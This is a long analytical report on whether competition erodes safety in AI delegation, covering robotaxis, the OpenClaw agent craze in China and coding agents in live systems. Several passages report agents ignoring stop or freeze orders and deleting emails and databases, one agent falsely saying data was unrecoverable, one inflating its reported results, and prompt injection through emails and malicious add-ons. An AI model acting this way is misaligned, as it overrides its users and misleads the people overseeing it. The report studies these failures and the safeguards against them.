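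The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers used crash reports to identify 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars that were serious enough that a driver would probably have had to call the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that this is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise or any other company because only Waymo's mileage was available.

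Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have had trouble detecting construction zones. The company began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In May 2026 it paused them and issued a recall because of this problem. A federal filing in June described more than a dozen cases in which its cars had driven into closed work zones, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo resumed the rides later that year.

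On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority, but its cars kept running on city streets.

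The ban is compatible with the crash record, because an average over hundreds of millions of miles on city streets is weak evidence about a rare situation in which a car might drive into a group of road workers. The regulator acted on near misses, before anyone was hurt. But Waymo had returned to the freeways with a correction that did not work, so even the most patient of the three companies misjudged when it was ready. Nothing on record shows that pressure from a rival hurried Waymo. Tesla launched a robotaxi service five months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, and Waymo could have been either responding to competition or following a plan it already had.

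### Tesla's robotaxis in late 2026

Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor safety. More than a year later, Lawrence Bonk wrote that the Austin fleet "might finally" be driving unsupervised (*Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, 2026). Expansion then sped up. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million by 3 September (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that this figure may include supervised driving (*Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, now carries passengers in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla plans to start in Miami on 10 December.

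It is too early to judge how safe the service is. In July Tesla's head of AI cited "zero notable incidents" in those first 380,000 miles, as Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. At the human crash rate in Waymo's comparison, drivers would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, and roughly a quarter of the time they would have none. A clean record over so few miles is therefore weak evidence of safety, even if "notable" covers every injury.

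Tesla's Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened during driverless taxi service at about 8 km/h or less, and the two that caused injuries happened in faster trials with a test driver. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the critical newsletter Motorhead (2026), argues from federal reports that the robotaxis' crashes are rising faster than their mileage. Without detailed mileage from Tesla, outsiders can't check this as they can for Waymo.

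Tesla provides clearer evidence of rivalry than the other three. For one week in October, its robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, declared victory. Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Companies that compete publicly on mileage have a reason to widen access quickly. However, this does not show that Tesla cut a particular safeguard to do so, and Tesla kept monitors in its cars for many months while Waymo was carrying passengers without them.

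### Do careful companies win?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts less damage from competition than the five-step argument does. It argues that companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes to be good business. It also argues that companies adopt AI slowly in sectors where mistakes can kill, because they must first show that it is reliable and regulators can stop them if they don't. If so, a company that drops its safeguards should fall behind its rivals, and they should have little reason to copy it.

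Uber and Cruise left the driverless-car business, while Waymo leads it, which fits well with the idea that care helps a company succeed. Permits are one link between the two, since Waymo still has the kind that Cruise lost. In the 2013 race model, every precaution slows a team down. But where a company needs a safety record to get permission to operate, some precautions help it expand, and the pressure to drop them is weaker.

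Three companies are a small sample, though, and Waymo had advantages besides caution. Alphabet could pay for over a decade of development with little revenue, and a poorer company with the same habits might have run out of money. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022 even though it had had no scandal like Cruise's. Better technology may also have helped Waymo as much as patience did, and good technology makes it easier to be safe.

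The prediction of slow adoption fits the first fourteen years better than the last three. Waymo's weekly rides have grown at least fiftyfold since May 2023, and the number of cities it serves tripled in a year. This could be the normal pattern of a company proving its system and then expanding. But the freeway incidents suggest that proving the system in one setting did not prove it for another. Office software faces fewer barriers to adoption than driverless cars do.

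The case also offers little support for the argument's last two steps. California took Waymo off its freeways within a week of the November incidents, and travellers could switch to other routes or to human drivers. A ban would be much more disruptive in a city that had lost most of its taxi drivers, but no American city has reached that point.

The main objection to generalising from this case is that carelessness on the roads is unusually easy to punish. People see crashes and often film them. The car belongs to an identifiable company, which has sensor recordings of the crash and must report it to federal regulators. Human drivers provide a standard for comparison. California also requires companies to earn permission before they operate. Under rules approved in April 2026, developers of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without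 one before they can apply to deploy, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. After the DMV approved Waymo's latest expansion, the company still had to seek the state utilities commission's approval of its passenger safety plan, according to a letter from the commission (CPUC, 2026).

Few other forms of delegation meet these conditions. If the payment agent at Birch, the wholesaler, starts to favour certain suppliers, there may be no single event to notice, no public record and no agreed human error rate to compare it with. Birch needs no licence to connect the agent to its bank account, so regulators have no licence to suspend. Its staff may lose the ability to check invoices without anyone reporting an accident. In such a market, a careless firm could keep its cost advantage for years, and its rivals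 would have reason to copy it.

Even on the roads, these protections depended on where a company operated and what it disclosed. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because Uber refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, where it did not need one. The states were competing for the industry, much as countries in one version of Critch's production web loosen their rules to attract companies. In San Francisco, officials depended on Cruise for the video that showed the most important fact about the 2023 crash, and some of them watched it over a bad connection.

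## OpenClaw: a personal AI agent with full access to its user's computer

OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI agent control its user's computer, became popular around the world in early 2026. Anyone can use such an agent without the kind of permit a company needs to run driverless taxis in California. OpenClaw's popularity surged in China, where technology companies rushed out their own versions and local governments offered money to people who built on it. Meanwhile, central government agencies issued warnings, and many state offices told staff to keep it off their work computers.

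The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the program in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. It became OpenClaw in January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns (Li, Shu and colleagues, *ASTELD*, 2026). OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can copy and change its code. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI, and the project moved to a foundation.

### What OpenClaw can reach

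Gordon (2026), in *‘Raise a lobster’*, explains that OpenClaw connects the user's computer and accounts to an AI model, which the user picks from an AI company. If a user on a train sends a WhatsApp message asking to move a dentist's appointment, OpenClaw passes the request to the model, along with its notes from earlier conversations. The model replies with an action, such as opening the calendar. OpenClaw carries out the action on the computer at home, gives the model the result, and repeats this until the job is done. It can also start work on a schedule, for example to check the inbox every morning.

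OpenClaw needs access to the user's email, calendar and messaging accounts, and often to files and the system's command line. Security researchers worry most about what they call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three could read a malicious email, follow an instruction hidden in it, and send the user's passwords to the attacker.

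Removing any one of the three makes such a theft much harder, but it also removes much of the reason to have the agent. An agent without access to private data can't see the calendar, one that can't read messages from strangers can't sort the inbox, and one that can't send anything leaves the user to send every reply. Li and colleagues conclude that the choices that made OpenClaw easy for non-technical people also caused its most serious vulnerabilities. Those choices include giving it deep access to the operating system and letting anyone publish add-ons, called skills, in its marketplace. None of the eight agent platforms they compared both ran mainly on the user's own machine and had the level of security a large company needs.

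### The rush in China

Users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, gave OpenClaw 60,000 stars in the four days after its last name change. By 3 March it had about 251,000, more than any other software project on the site. A star is a kind of bookmark, so these figures measure interest rather than use.

On Friday 6 March, nearly 1,000 people, including students, office workers and retirees, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. Chinese users called this "raising a lobster", after the program's red logo. Many of them needed the help. Xiong's *Raising Claws* describes a lawyer who took two attempts and seven hours to get the program running.

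Chinese companies soon made installation much easier. According to Xiong, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba launched their own versions on 9 March. Tencent's QClaw took instructions through WeChat, which has 1.3 billion monthly users, and carried them out on the user's computer. The AI company Zhipu followed on 10 March with a one-click installer. Phone makers joined in. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) dates Xiaomi's first tests to 6 March, Honor's announcement to 10 March and Huawei's to 11 March.

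Some of this work had started before the queue formed. Tencent's cloud division had spent weeks on a simpler installer, and the startup Moonshot had released its version in February. Copying was also easy, because the companies could build on the same free code. Xiong argues that they were therefore competing to be the app through which people give orders to their agents.

They also had services to sell. China Innovation Watch points out that installation was free but Tencent charged for cloud servers and model use. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and agents use a lot of tokens, though estimates vary widely. The founder of the security company 360 said agents use "hundreds of times" more than a chatbot conversation, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine* puts the figure at five to thirty times more per task. Chinese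 models were much cheaper than foreign ones. One founder told Caixin that two tasks cost about 1 yuan (14 cents) with a Chinese model and $9 with a foreign one.

Investors rewarded companies that joined the OpenClaw craze. Shares in MiniMax, which had released a version called MaxClaw, rose 27.4% in less than a week, although the company had just reported a loss of $1.8 billion on revenue of $79 million. At one point MiniMax was worth more than Baidu, whose revenue was over 230 times larger.

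Not all the Chinese versions had OpenClaw's access to the user's own computer. Baidu, for example, ran the agent in an isolated cloud environment, where it couldn't delete the photos on a laptop but could still misuse any account the user connected to it. Engineers at ByteDance's cloud division warned that moving to the cloud does not remove the risks without strict isolation and logging. Even so, some companies competed partly by offering a safer version, which we would not expect in a simple race to the bottom.

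### Local subsidies and central restrictions

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft measures on 7 March, the day after the queue. Six districts released similar drafts within one week, according to *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026). The table gives the main offers from four of them.

| District | Main offers |
|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | Up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) of investment in a start-up; up to 40% of what a company spends on agents, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year; up to 2 million yuan for important code and applications; three months of free computing power |
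| Wuxi High-Tech Zone | Up to 5 million yuan ($730,000), mainly for industrial and robotics applications; up to three years without rent for one-person companies |
| Hefei High-Tech Zone | Up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers, data and investment |
| Changshu | Free installation and training; awards for good applications |

Gordon describes Longgang's 10 million yuan as a grant, but the Longgang District Government's draft *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* specifies an equity investment, so the investor would own part of the company. The draft was open for public comment until 6 April, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*.

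Under Longgang's proposal, a company that spent 1 million yuan on agents could get up to 400,000 back, so it would have a reason to buy them even if no competitor did. But the districts were clearly competing. Cheng argues that they used to measure success by the firms and workers they attracted, and are now starting to count running agents and the computing power they use. Christiano's worry about easily measured targets applies here, since a district can raise the number of running agents without anyone getting useful work from them.

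In a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, an official in an eastern province called many of these policies "simply following the trend" and said that a government that did not keep talking about AI might "appear to lag behind". Her government had pushed the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier and had since mostly switched to a ByteDance product. Local governments also worried about unemployment and hoped that agents would let more people run a company alone.

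The central government's agencies were more concerned about leaks and cyberattacks. In early February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that badly configured installations could expose users to both. The national computer emergency team issued an alert in the second week of March. MLex's *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (2026) describes the alert as part of an attempt to cool the frenzy. By 11 March government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some notices also covered personal phones on company networks, while others only required approval before installation, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*.

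Longgang's subsidies were mostly for start-ups and private companies, while the restrictions mostly covered government offices and banks. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* reports that Beijing was also urging every sector to adopt AI through its "AI+" programme, and that a state-backed computing platform gave each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens. There was no unified national policy on OpenClaw in March, so a district could treat AI+ as encouragement to go ahead. Local officials risked looking slow immediately if they ignored the craze, whereas the risk of a leak was less certain and might fall on someone else.

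Chinese versions of the agent made the two aims easier to combine, because they used Chinese models and kept data on domestic servers or the user's machine. Futian, another district of Shenzhen, used agents to analyse residents' complaints and screen permit applications, and assigned an official to supervise each one. In May three central bodies issued joint guidance that encouraged safe use of agents and described nineteen applications.

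### Counting the installations

In mid-March, China had 85,000 active OpenClaw installations and the United States had 48,900, according to figures from the security company SecurityScorecard cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. SecurityScorecard finds installations by scanning the internet, which misses computers that don't respond to outside connections, so the real totals were probably higher. Tencent's cloud service alone passed 100,000 OpenClaw users. The gap between the countries may also be misleading. If Chinese users were more likely to rent cloud servers and Americans to use a computer at home, a scan would find a larger share of the Chinese installations.

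Installations that anyone on the internet can reach are also a security problem. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports more than 21,000 of them on 31 January, with the largest share in the United States. SecurityScorecard later found more than 40,000, most of them in China. It judged 63% vulnerable, and an attacker could have taken over the host computer in 12,812 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) records data breaches and takeovers in several countries. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* argues that the immediate danger came from this access and exposure, not from agents acting on their own.

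SecurityScorecard's count peaked at 135,000 in February, and Censys found 63,070 on 31 March. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) attributes the fall to software fixes and safer settings. That is plausible, but the two companies were probably not counting the same thing, because Censys's worldwide total is lower than SecurityScorecard's figure for China alone two weeks earlier. CyberDesserts also acknowledges that when an owner closes the outside connection, the agent drops out of the count but keeps all its permissions on the machine.

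### What users reported

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had repeatedly told her agent not to act without her confirmation. It began deleting her emails anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to Fudan University. Her rule was only an instruction to the model, and nothing on the computer blocked deletions she hadn't approved.

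OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, posed a different danger. The security company Koi Security checked 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's marketplace and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Later reports raised the number to 1,184 as the investigation widened.

The broadest study of users' problems, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), appeared in October 2026. The researchers collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July. Two AI models picked out possible security reports, which the researchers checked by hand, keeping 162. They added 180 security problems from OpenClaw's GitHub page. They counted 521 weaknesses in total, because one report could reveal several.

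| Type of weakness | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 35.3% | An agent sends messages without the owner's permission |
| Exposure | 18.4% | Outsiders can see private chats or files |
| Injection | 16.7% | An agent treats text in an email as an instruction |
| Execution | 11.7% | An add-on runs harmful code with the agent's permissions |
| Secrets | 6.7% | Passwords sit in ordinary text files |
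| Network | 4.2% | A control page is open to the internet |
| Resources | 3.5% | An agent retries a task overnight and uses about 2 million tokens |
| Monitoring | 3.5% | There is no record of what the agent did |

These shares are based on what people reported, so they don't measure how often things go wrong. Users rarely post when nothing has gone wrong, and they can't report a theft they never notice. The study also leaves out companies' private systems. But it does show which problems users and developers noticed, and more than a third of the weaknesses concerned who or what could get access.

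Akhond and colleagues also collected 543 pieces of advice from Reddit users. The most common was to limit the agent's access (27%), followed by isolating it from the rest of the computer (17%). Another 10% recommended human approval or similar controls. One user, for example, suggested giving the agent a key that only let it propose code changes. The researchers think that users were often making up for missing or weak safeguards, and that developers should build such protections in by default.

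Steinberger gave the agent broad access from the start, when it was a personal experiment with no market to win. This differs from the third step of the argument, in which an operator drops an existing check to keep up with a rival. Competition later helped spread the design, or versions of it, to far more computers.

### After the spring

Interest in OpenClaw grew more slowly from 24 March, when the project went from gaining about 4,000 stars a day to fewer than 1,000. Its developers still released version 2.0 at the end of August and another version in October. According to TechSpot, version 2.0 had contributions from 933 people and more than 16,000 changes, about half of all the changes in the project's history. Many people were therefore still working on OpenClaw, but these figures don't measure how many still used it.

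Version 2.0 made the design safer by giving owners tighter control over who can give the agent orders, what it can reach, and where it can send passwords and keys. SiliconANGLE notes that users still had to secure their own installations. The blogger huizhou92 points out in *OpenClaw 2.0 Makes Installation Easy* that the sandbox, which separates the agent from the rest of the computer, remained off by default. Users who kept the default settings therefore lacked one of the most useful protections.

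Large companies adopted the idea of an always-on agent. Alibaba released MuleRun in May, promising that it would run code and automate tasks safely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was building a replacement for OpenClaw, and the chipmaker NVIDIA produced a security layer for businesses. Anthropic began charging its coding subscribers extra to connect to OpenClaw, citing engineering constraints, while it improved its own agent. In China, many users moved to domestic versions they considered safer or easier to control, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). A fall in OpenClaw's popularity would therefore not mean people had given up personal agents.

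### Competition and fashion

Competition explains much of the companies' behavior. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba launched similar services on the same day, and each stood to lose users to whichever app became the usual way to reach an agent. But they were also responding to the same visible demand, so the timing alone doesn't prove that each launched because of the others. The districts' nearly identical policies, released within days of each other, are better evidence of copying, and the official's comments provide a motive.

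Among ordinary users, the craze looks more like fashion. *OpenClaw AI mania in China* describes one user with a business reason, a ski brand owner who queued at Tencent and hoped to cut costs, which would be worthwhile whether or not other ski brands did the same. Many others seem to have feared missing out. A technology blogger complained that people worried about paying for OpenClaw if they installed it and about falling behind if they didn't. State media tried to calm widespread anxiety that people who didn't master agents would be shut out of the job market.

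That fear could have spread OpenClaw even if the agent gave nobody an advantage. One content creator's agent reported publishing five posts when it had published three, and made up the growth in followers. Steinberger told Bloomberg that employees at many Chinese companies might get fired for not using OpenClaw. That would be real pressure if true, but he created the program and was giving an impression. There is no documented case of a Chinese business losing customers because it refused to use the agent.

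It was also easy to stop using OpenClaw. Within days of the queue at Tencent, sellers on the resale site Xianyu were offering to remove it for about 299 yuan ($44). That is much less than it cost Klarna to rehire staff, and most of these users had not yet let anyone go or lost the ability to do tasks such as answering email themselves.

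## Coding agents in live company systems

Many companies now give their programmers coding agents, which help to maintain the software the business runs on. Taking back these agents' access is harder than removing OpenClaw from a laptop, which took little effort.

A programmer might tell a coding agent that customers are seeing the wrong price at checkout. The agent reads the code, edits it, runs commands to test the change, reads any error messages and tries again until the tests pass. It can do most of this in a development environment, a copy of the system where mistakes harm nobody. But it can also reach the production environment, the live system with real customers and their data, if someone supplies the password or runs the agent from an account that already has access. A command meant to clear test data can then delete real customer data.

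*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) recounts how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live website while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a new laptop. Because of a small setup mistake, the agent could not distinguish the live system from duplicates it was supposed to clean up. It erased the whole site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from his hosting company, and said he had relied too much on the agent by letting it both make and execute the changes.

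Users can choose how much a coding agent does without asking. The names vary between products, but the main settings are these:

| Setting | What happens before the agent acts |
|---|---|
| Planning only | The agent suggests changes and cannot make them |
| Manual approval | A person approves each edit or command |
| Standing permission | The agent runs any command that fits rules the user wrote earlier, and asks about the rest |
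| Automated check | Another program blocks actions that look dangerous and lets the rest through |
| No checks | The agent runs everything immediately |

A company can also limit what the agent can reach, whatever the setting. An agent without access to the live database cannot delete it.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit's agent builds applications for people who describe what they want in ordinary language, a practice known as vibe coding. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with it. The agent then deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

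Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr's account, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so his order was only an instruction to the agent, like the one that failed to protect Summer Yue's emails from OpenClaw.

Replit had granted the access by designing its product so that each app had a single database for both testing and live use, which the agent could change. Lemkin did not know this. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data, but he restored it himself. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. A language model will produce a plausible explanation when asked, so this is poor evidence of what went wrong. The shared database is enough to explain why one bad command did so much damage.

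Nobody seems to have pressed Lemkin to use the agent. He was trying it out, and his app was only days old. Replit had competitors, such as Lovable and Cursor, and one database is quicker to set up than two, so competition may have favoured the riskier single-database design. But there is no record that Replit chose it for that reason. Replit also advertised safety, and its website called it "the safest place for vibe coding", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

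Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025). Within 72 hours he had announced separate databases for testing and live use, easier recovery, and a planning-only setting. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. Lemkin's company welcomed the changes but doubted that they could truly enforce a freeze. Replit responded to a public failure by reducing its agent's access even while it was competing for customers, which counts against the third step of the argument.

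### Amazon's outage and its rebuttal

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, had a 13-hour outage in one of its services. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not obtained a second person's approval, as Amazon normally required.

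Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming a misconfigured role (an account with the wrong permissions) and saying the same thing could happen with any tool or none. It said the outage had affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon had told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. A spokesperson told GeekWire that this one happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

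The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. A person had too much access, the agent inherited it, and nobody else had to approve the change. Amazon is right that a human engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. But it did not deny that Kiro had deleted it, which is an unusual way to repair a live system.

Afterwards, Amazon required a second person's review for access to production and gave staff more training. The SEC thought a similar check could have saved Knight Capital, whose accident was far larger.

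Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including six hours when customers could not check out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents until someone deleted the reference. A senior executive also wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI. It said that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. If so, human approval did not protect the site, because the engineer trusted the tool's advice.

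### Targets for using AI

Amazon had a commercial interest in Kiro, which it also sells to other companies. About a month before the December outage, it told its engineers that it did not plan to support additional third-party coding tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking them closely.

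By May 2026 one employee was describing "so much pressure" to use the tools, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon also ran a leaderboard of employees' AI use, which it later shut down. The company said the leaderboard had achieved its aim, but several employees suspected it was shut down because of cheating and waste. One told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they were not using AI enough. At Meta, an employee built a similar leaderboard covering about 85,000 workers. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or roughly 700 million per worker. Token counts are a poor measure of useful work, because an agent that fails repeatedly can use more tokens than one that succeeds immediately.

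A target for using AI gives people a reason to hand work to AI that they might otherwise have done themselves, and no credit for checking the result. It does not require them to skip reviews, and nothing on record connects the target to the missing approval in December.

There is better evidence that companies copied each other. Nolan attributes the push partly to executives' fear of missing out on gains that others were reporting. Anthropic said that AI wrote 70–90% of its code, and Spotify's co-chief executive said that the company's best developers had not written a line since December. The evidence for the gains was weaker. Bain & Company found in September 2025 that savings from AI in programming had been modest. In a survey two months earlier, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI's output used up most of the time it had saved. CodeRabbit, which sells code reviews, compared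 470 sets of changes and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. Agents have improved a lot since 2025, so these results may no longer hold. But they suggest that some companies copied their rivals before they had good evidence of an advantage.

### From approving to interrupting

One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people come to rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides wider evidence from millions of interactions. Anthropic sells the agent it studied and benefits if customers trust the agent with more work.

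Anthropic used two sets of data. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it could see only single actions, such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on its models. It sampled nearly a million of these actions.

| Measure | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | Claude Code | About 20% for newer users, over 40% for those with 750 sessions |
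| Turns that the user interrupted | Claude Code | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Typical length of a turn | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in a thousand | Claude Code | Under 25 minutes in autumn 2025, over 45 by January 2026 |
| Actions with some human involvement | Customers' agents | 73% |
| Actions that appeared irreversible | Customers' agents | 0.8% |

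A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when many new users were joining.

Experienced users approved fewer actions in advance and interrupted more often. Anthropic concludes that they were still overseeing the agent by watching it and stepping in when necessary. That is a reasonable reading, but many interruptions had little to do with safety. By Anthropic's classification, 32% were to supply missing information or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. That helps only if the agent recognises that it is unsure, and Replit's agent gave a confident but false answer about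 the lost data.

The figures for customers' agents are less certain, because Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify each action. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 actions in this sample alone.

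Claude Code's users, then, were changing how they oversaw the agent more than they were giving up oversight. The study does not show that the new approach catches as many mistakes as the old one. A person who steps in has to notice the problem in time, which is difficult when an agent can delete a database in seconds.

### When a program gives the approval

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced manual approval with "auto mode" as Claude Code's default on most of its subscription plans. In auto mode, an automated check examines each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

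Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the reasons for the change. Users were approving 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. About half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

Anthropic then tested whether approvals worked. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks, and in each session it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these, or 13.6%, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The testers also showed the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

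The automated check missed only six of the commands that people rejected. It caught 937 commands alone and would have caught 943 combined with human review, so a tired human reviewer added almost nothing. But the testers were working on an artificial project and had nothing to lose, and programmers might look harder at a command that could delete their own customers' data. The programmer Willison agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production.

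People review an agent's plans better than its individual requests. The same users rejected 3% of single requests but 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting. That is encouraging for the kind of review Amazon introduced, in which a colleague looks at a whole change instead of answering hundreds of small questions.

Auto mode fits the third step of the argument only in part. Anthropic removed an approval step that slowed people down, and says that teams using the new setting complete about 25% more code changes. But the program that replaced human approval performed better than the people did, so speed and safety did not conflict here, at least in Anthropic's own tests. Customers do now depend on one company's program, and if it consistently misses some kind of harmful action, every customer is exposed to the same failure.

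Rivals have also started to compete on this kind of safety. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could hijack coding agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model using OpenAI's equivalent setting. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results. Advertising such a comparison gives the rival a reason to improve, which could start a race to the top.

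### What developers disclose

Buyers can reward the safer product only if they can compare how safe the products are. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in the index but left out products that only write code.

The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to the AI model inside it. Nine had reported capability scores. Developers may well run tests that they don't publish, and only four gave substantive comments when the researchers asked them to correct the entries. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories, so the best data on oversight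 may come from an unusually open company.

The index also recorded whether users could stop an agent. Twenty products documented a way to pause or stop, but four that act on their own documented none. On some business platforms, a customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If users are moving from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong, a usable stop button becomes the main safeguard. If Birch, the wholesaler, noticed its agent paying a false invoice on such a platform, it might have to halt all its payments to stop that one.

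### How many firms use agents

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that firms will adopt AI slowly. If so, accidents like Replit's will happen to a minority of early users, and other firms will have time to learn from them.

Survey results depend heavily on the question. In mid-2025, 62% of respondents to a McKinsey survey, which Staufer and colleagues cite, said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, and a single trial would count as experimenting. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks whether firms use AI of any kind. In 2025, 20% of EU firms with ten or more workers did, up from 13.5% the year before. Firms that let agents act on live systems must be a smaller group still.

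Use is also concentrated in software, which made up nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample. No other field accounted for more than a few per cent, although the method exaggerates software's share because coding takes many small actions. Roytburg cites other Anthropic research which found that even in software and mathematics, AI was automating only about a third of tasks, when it could in theory have handled 94%. Anthropic named legal constraints among the causes. Software is easier to check than most work because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Lawyers and doctors have no equivalent test, and may be slower to trust an agent.

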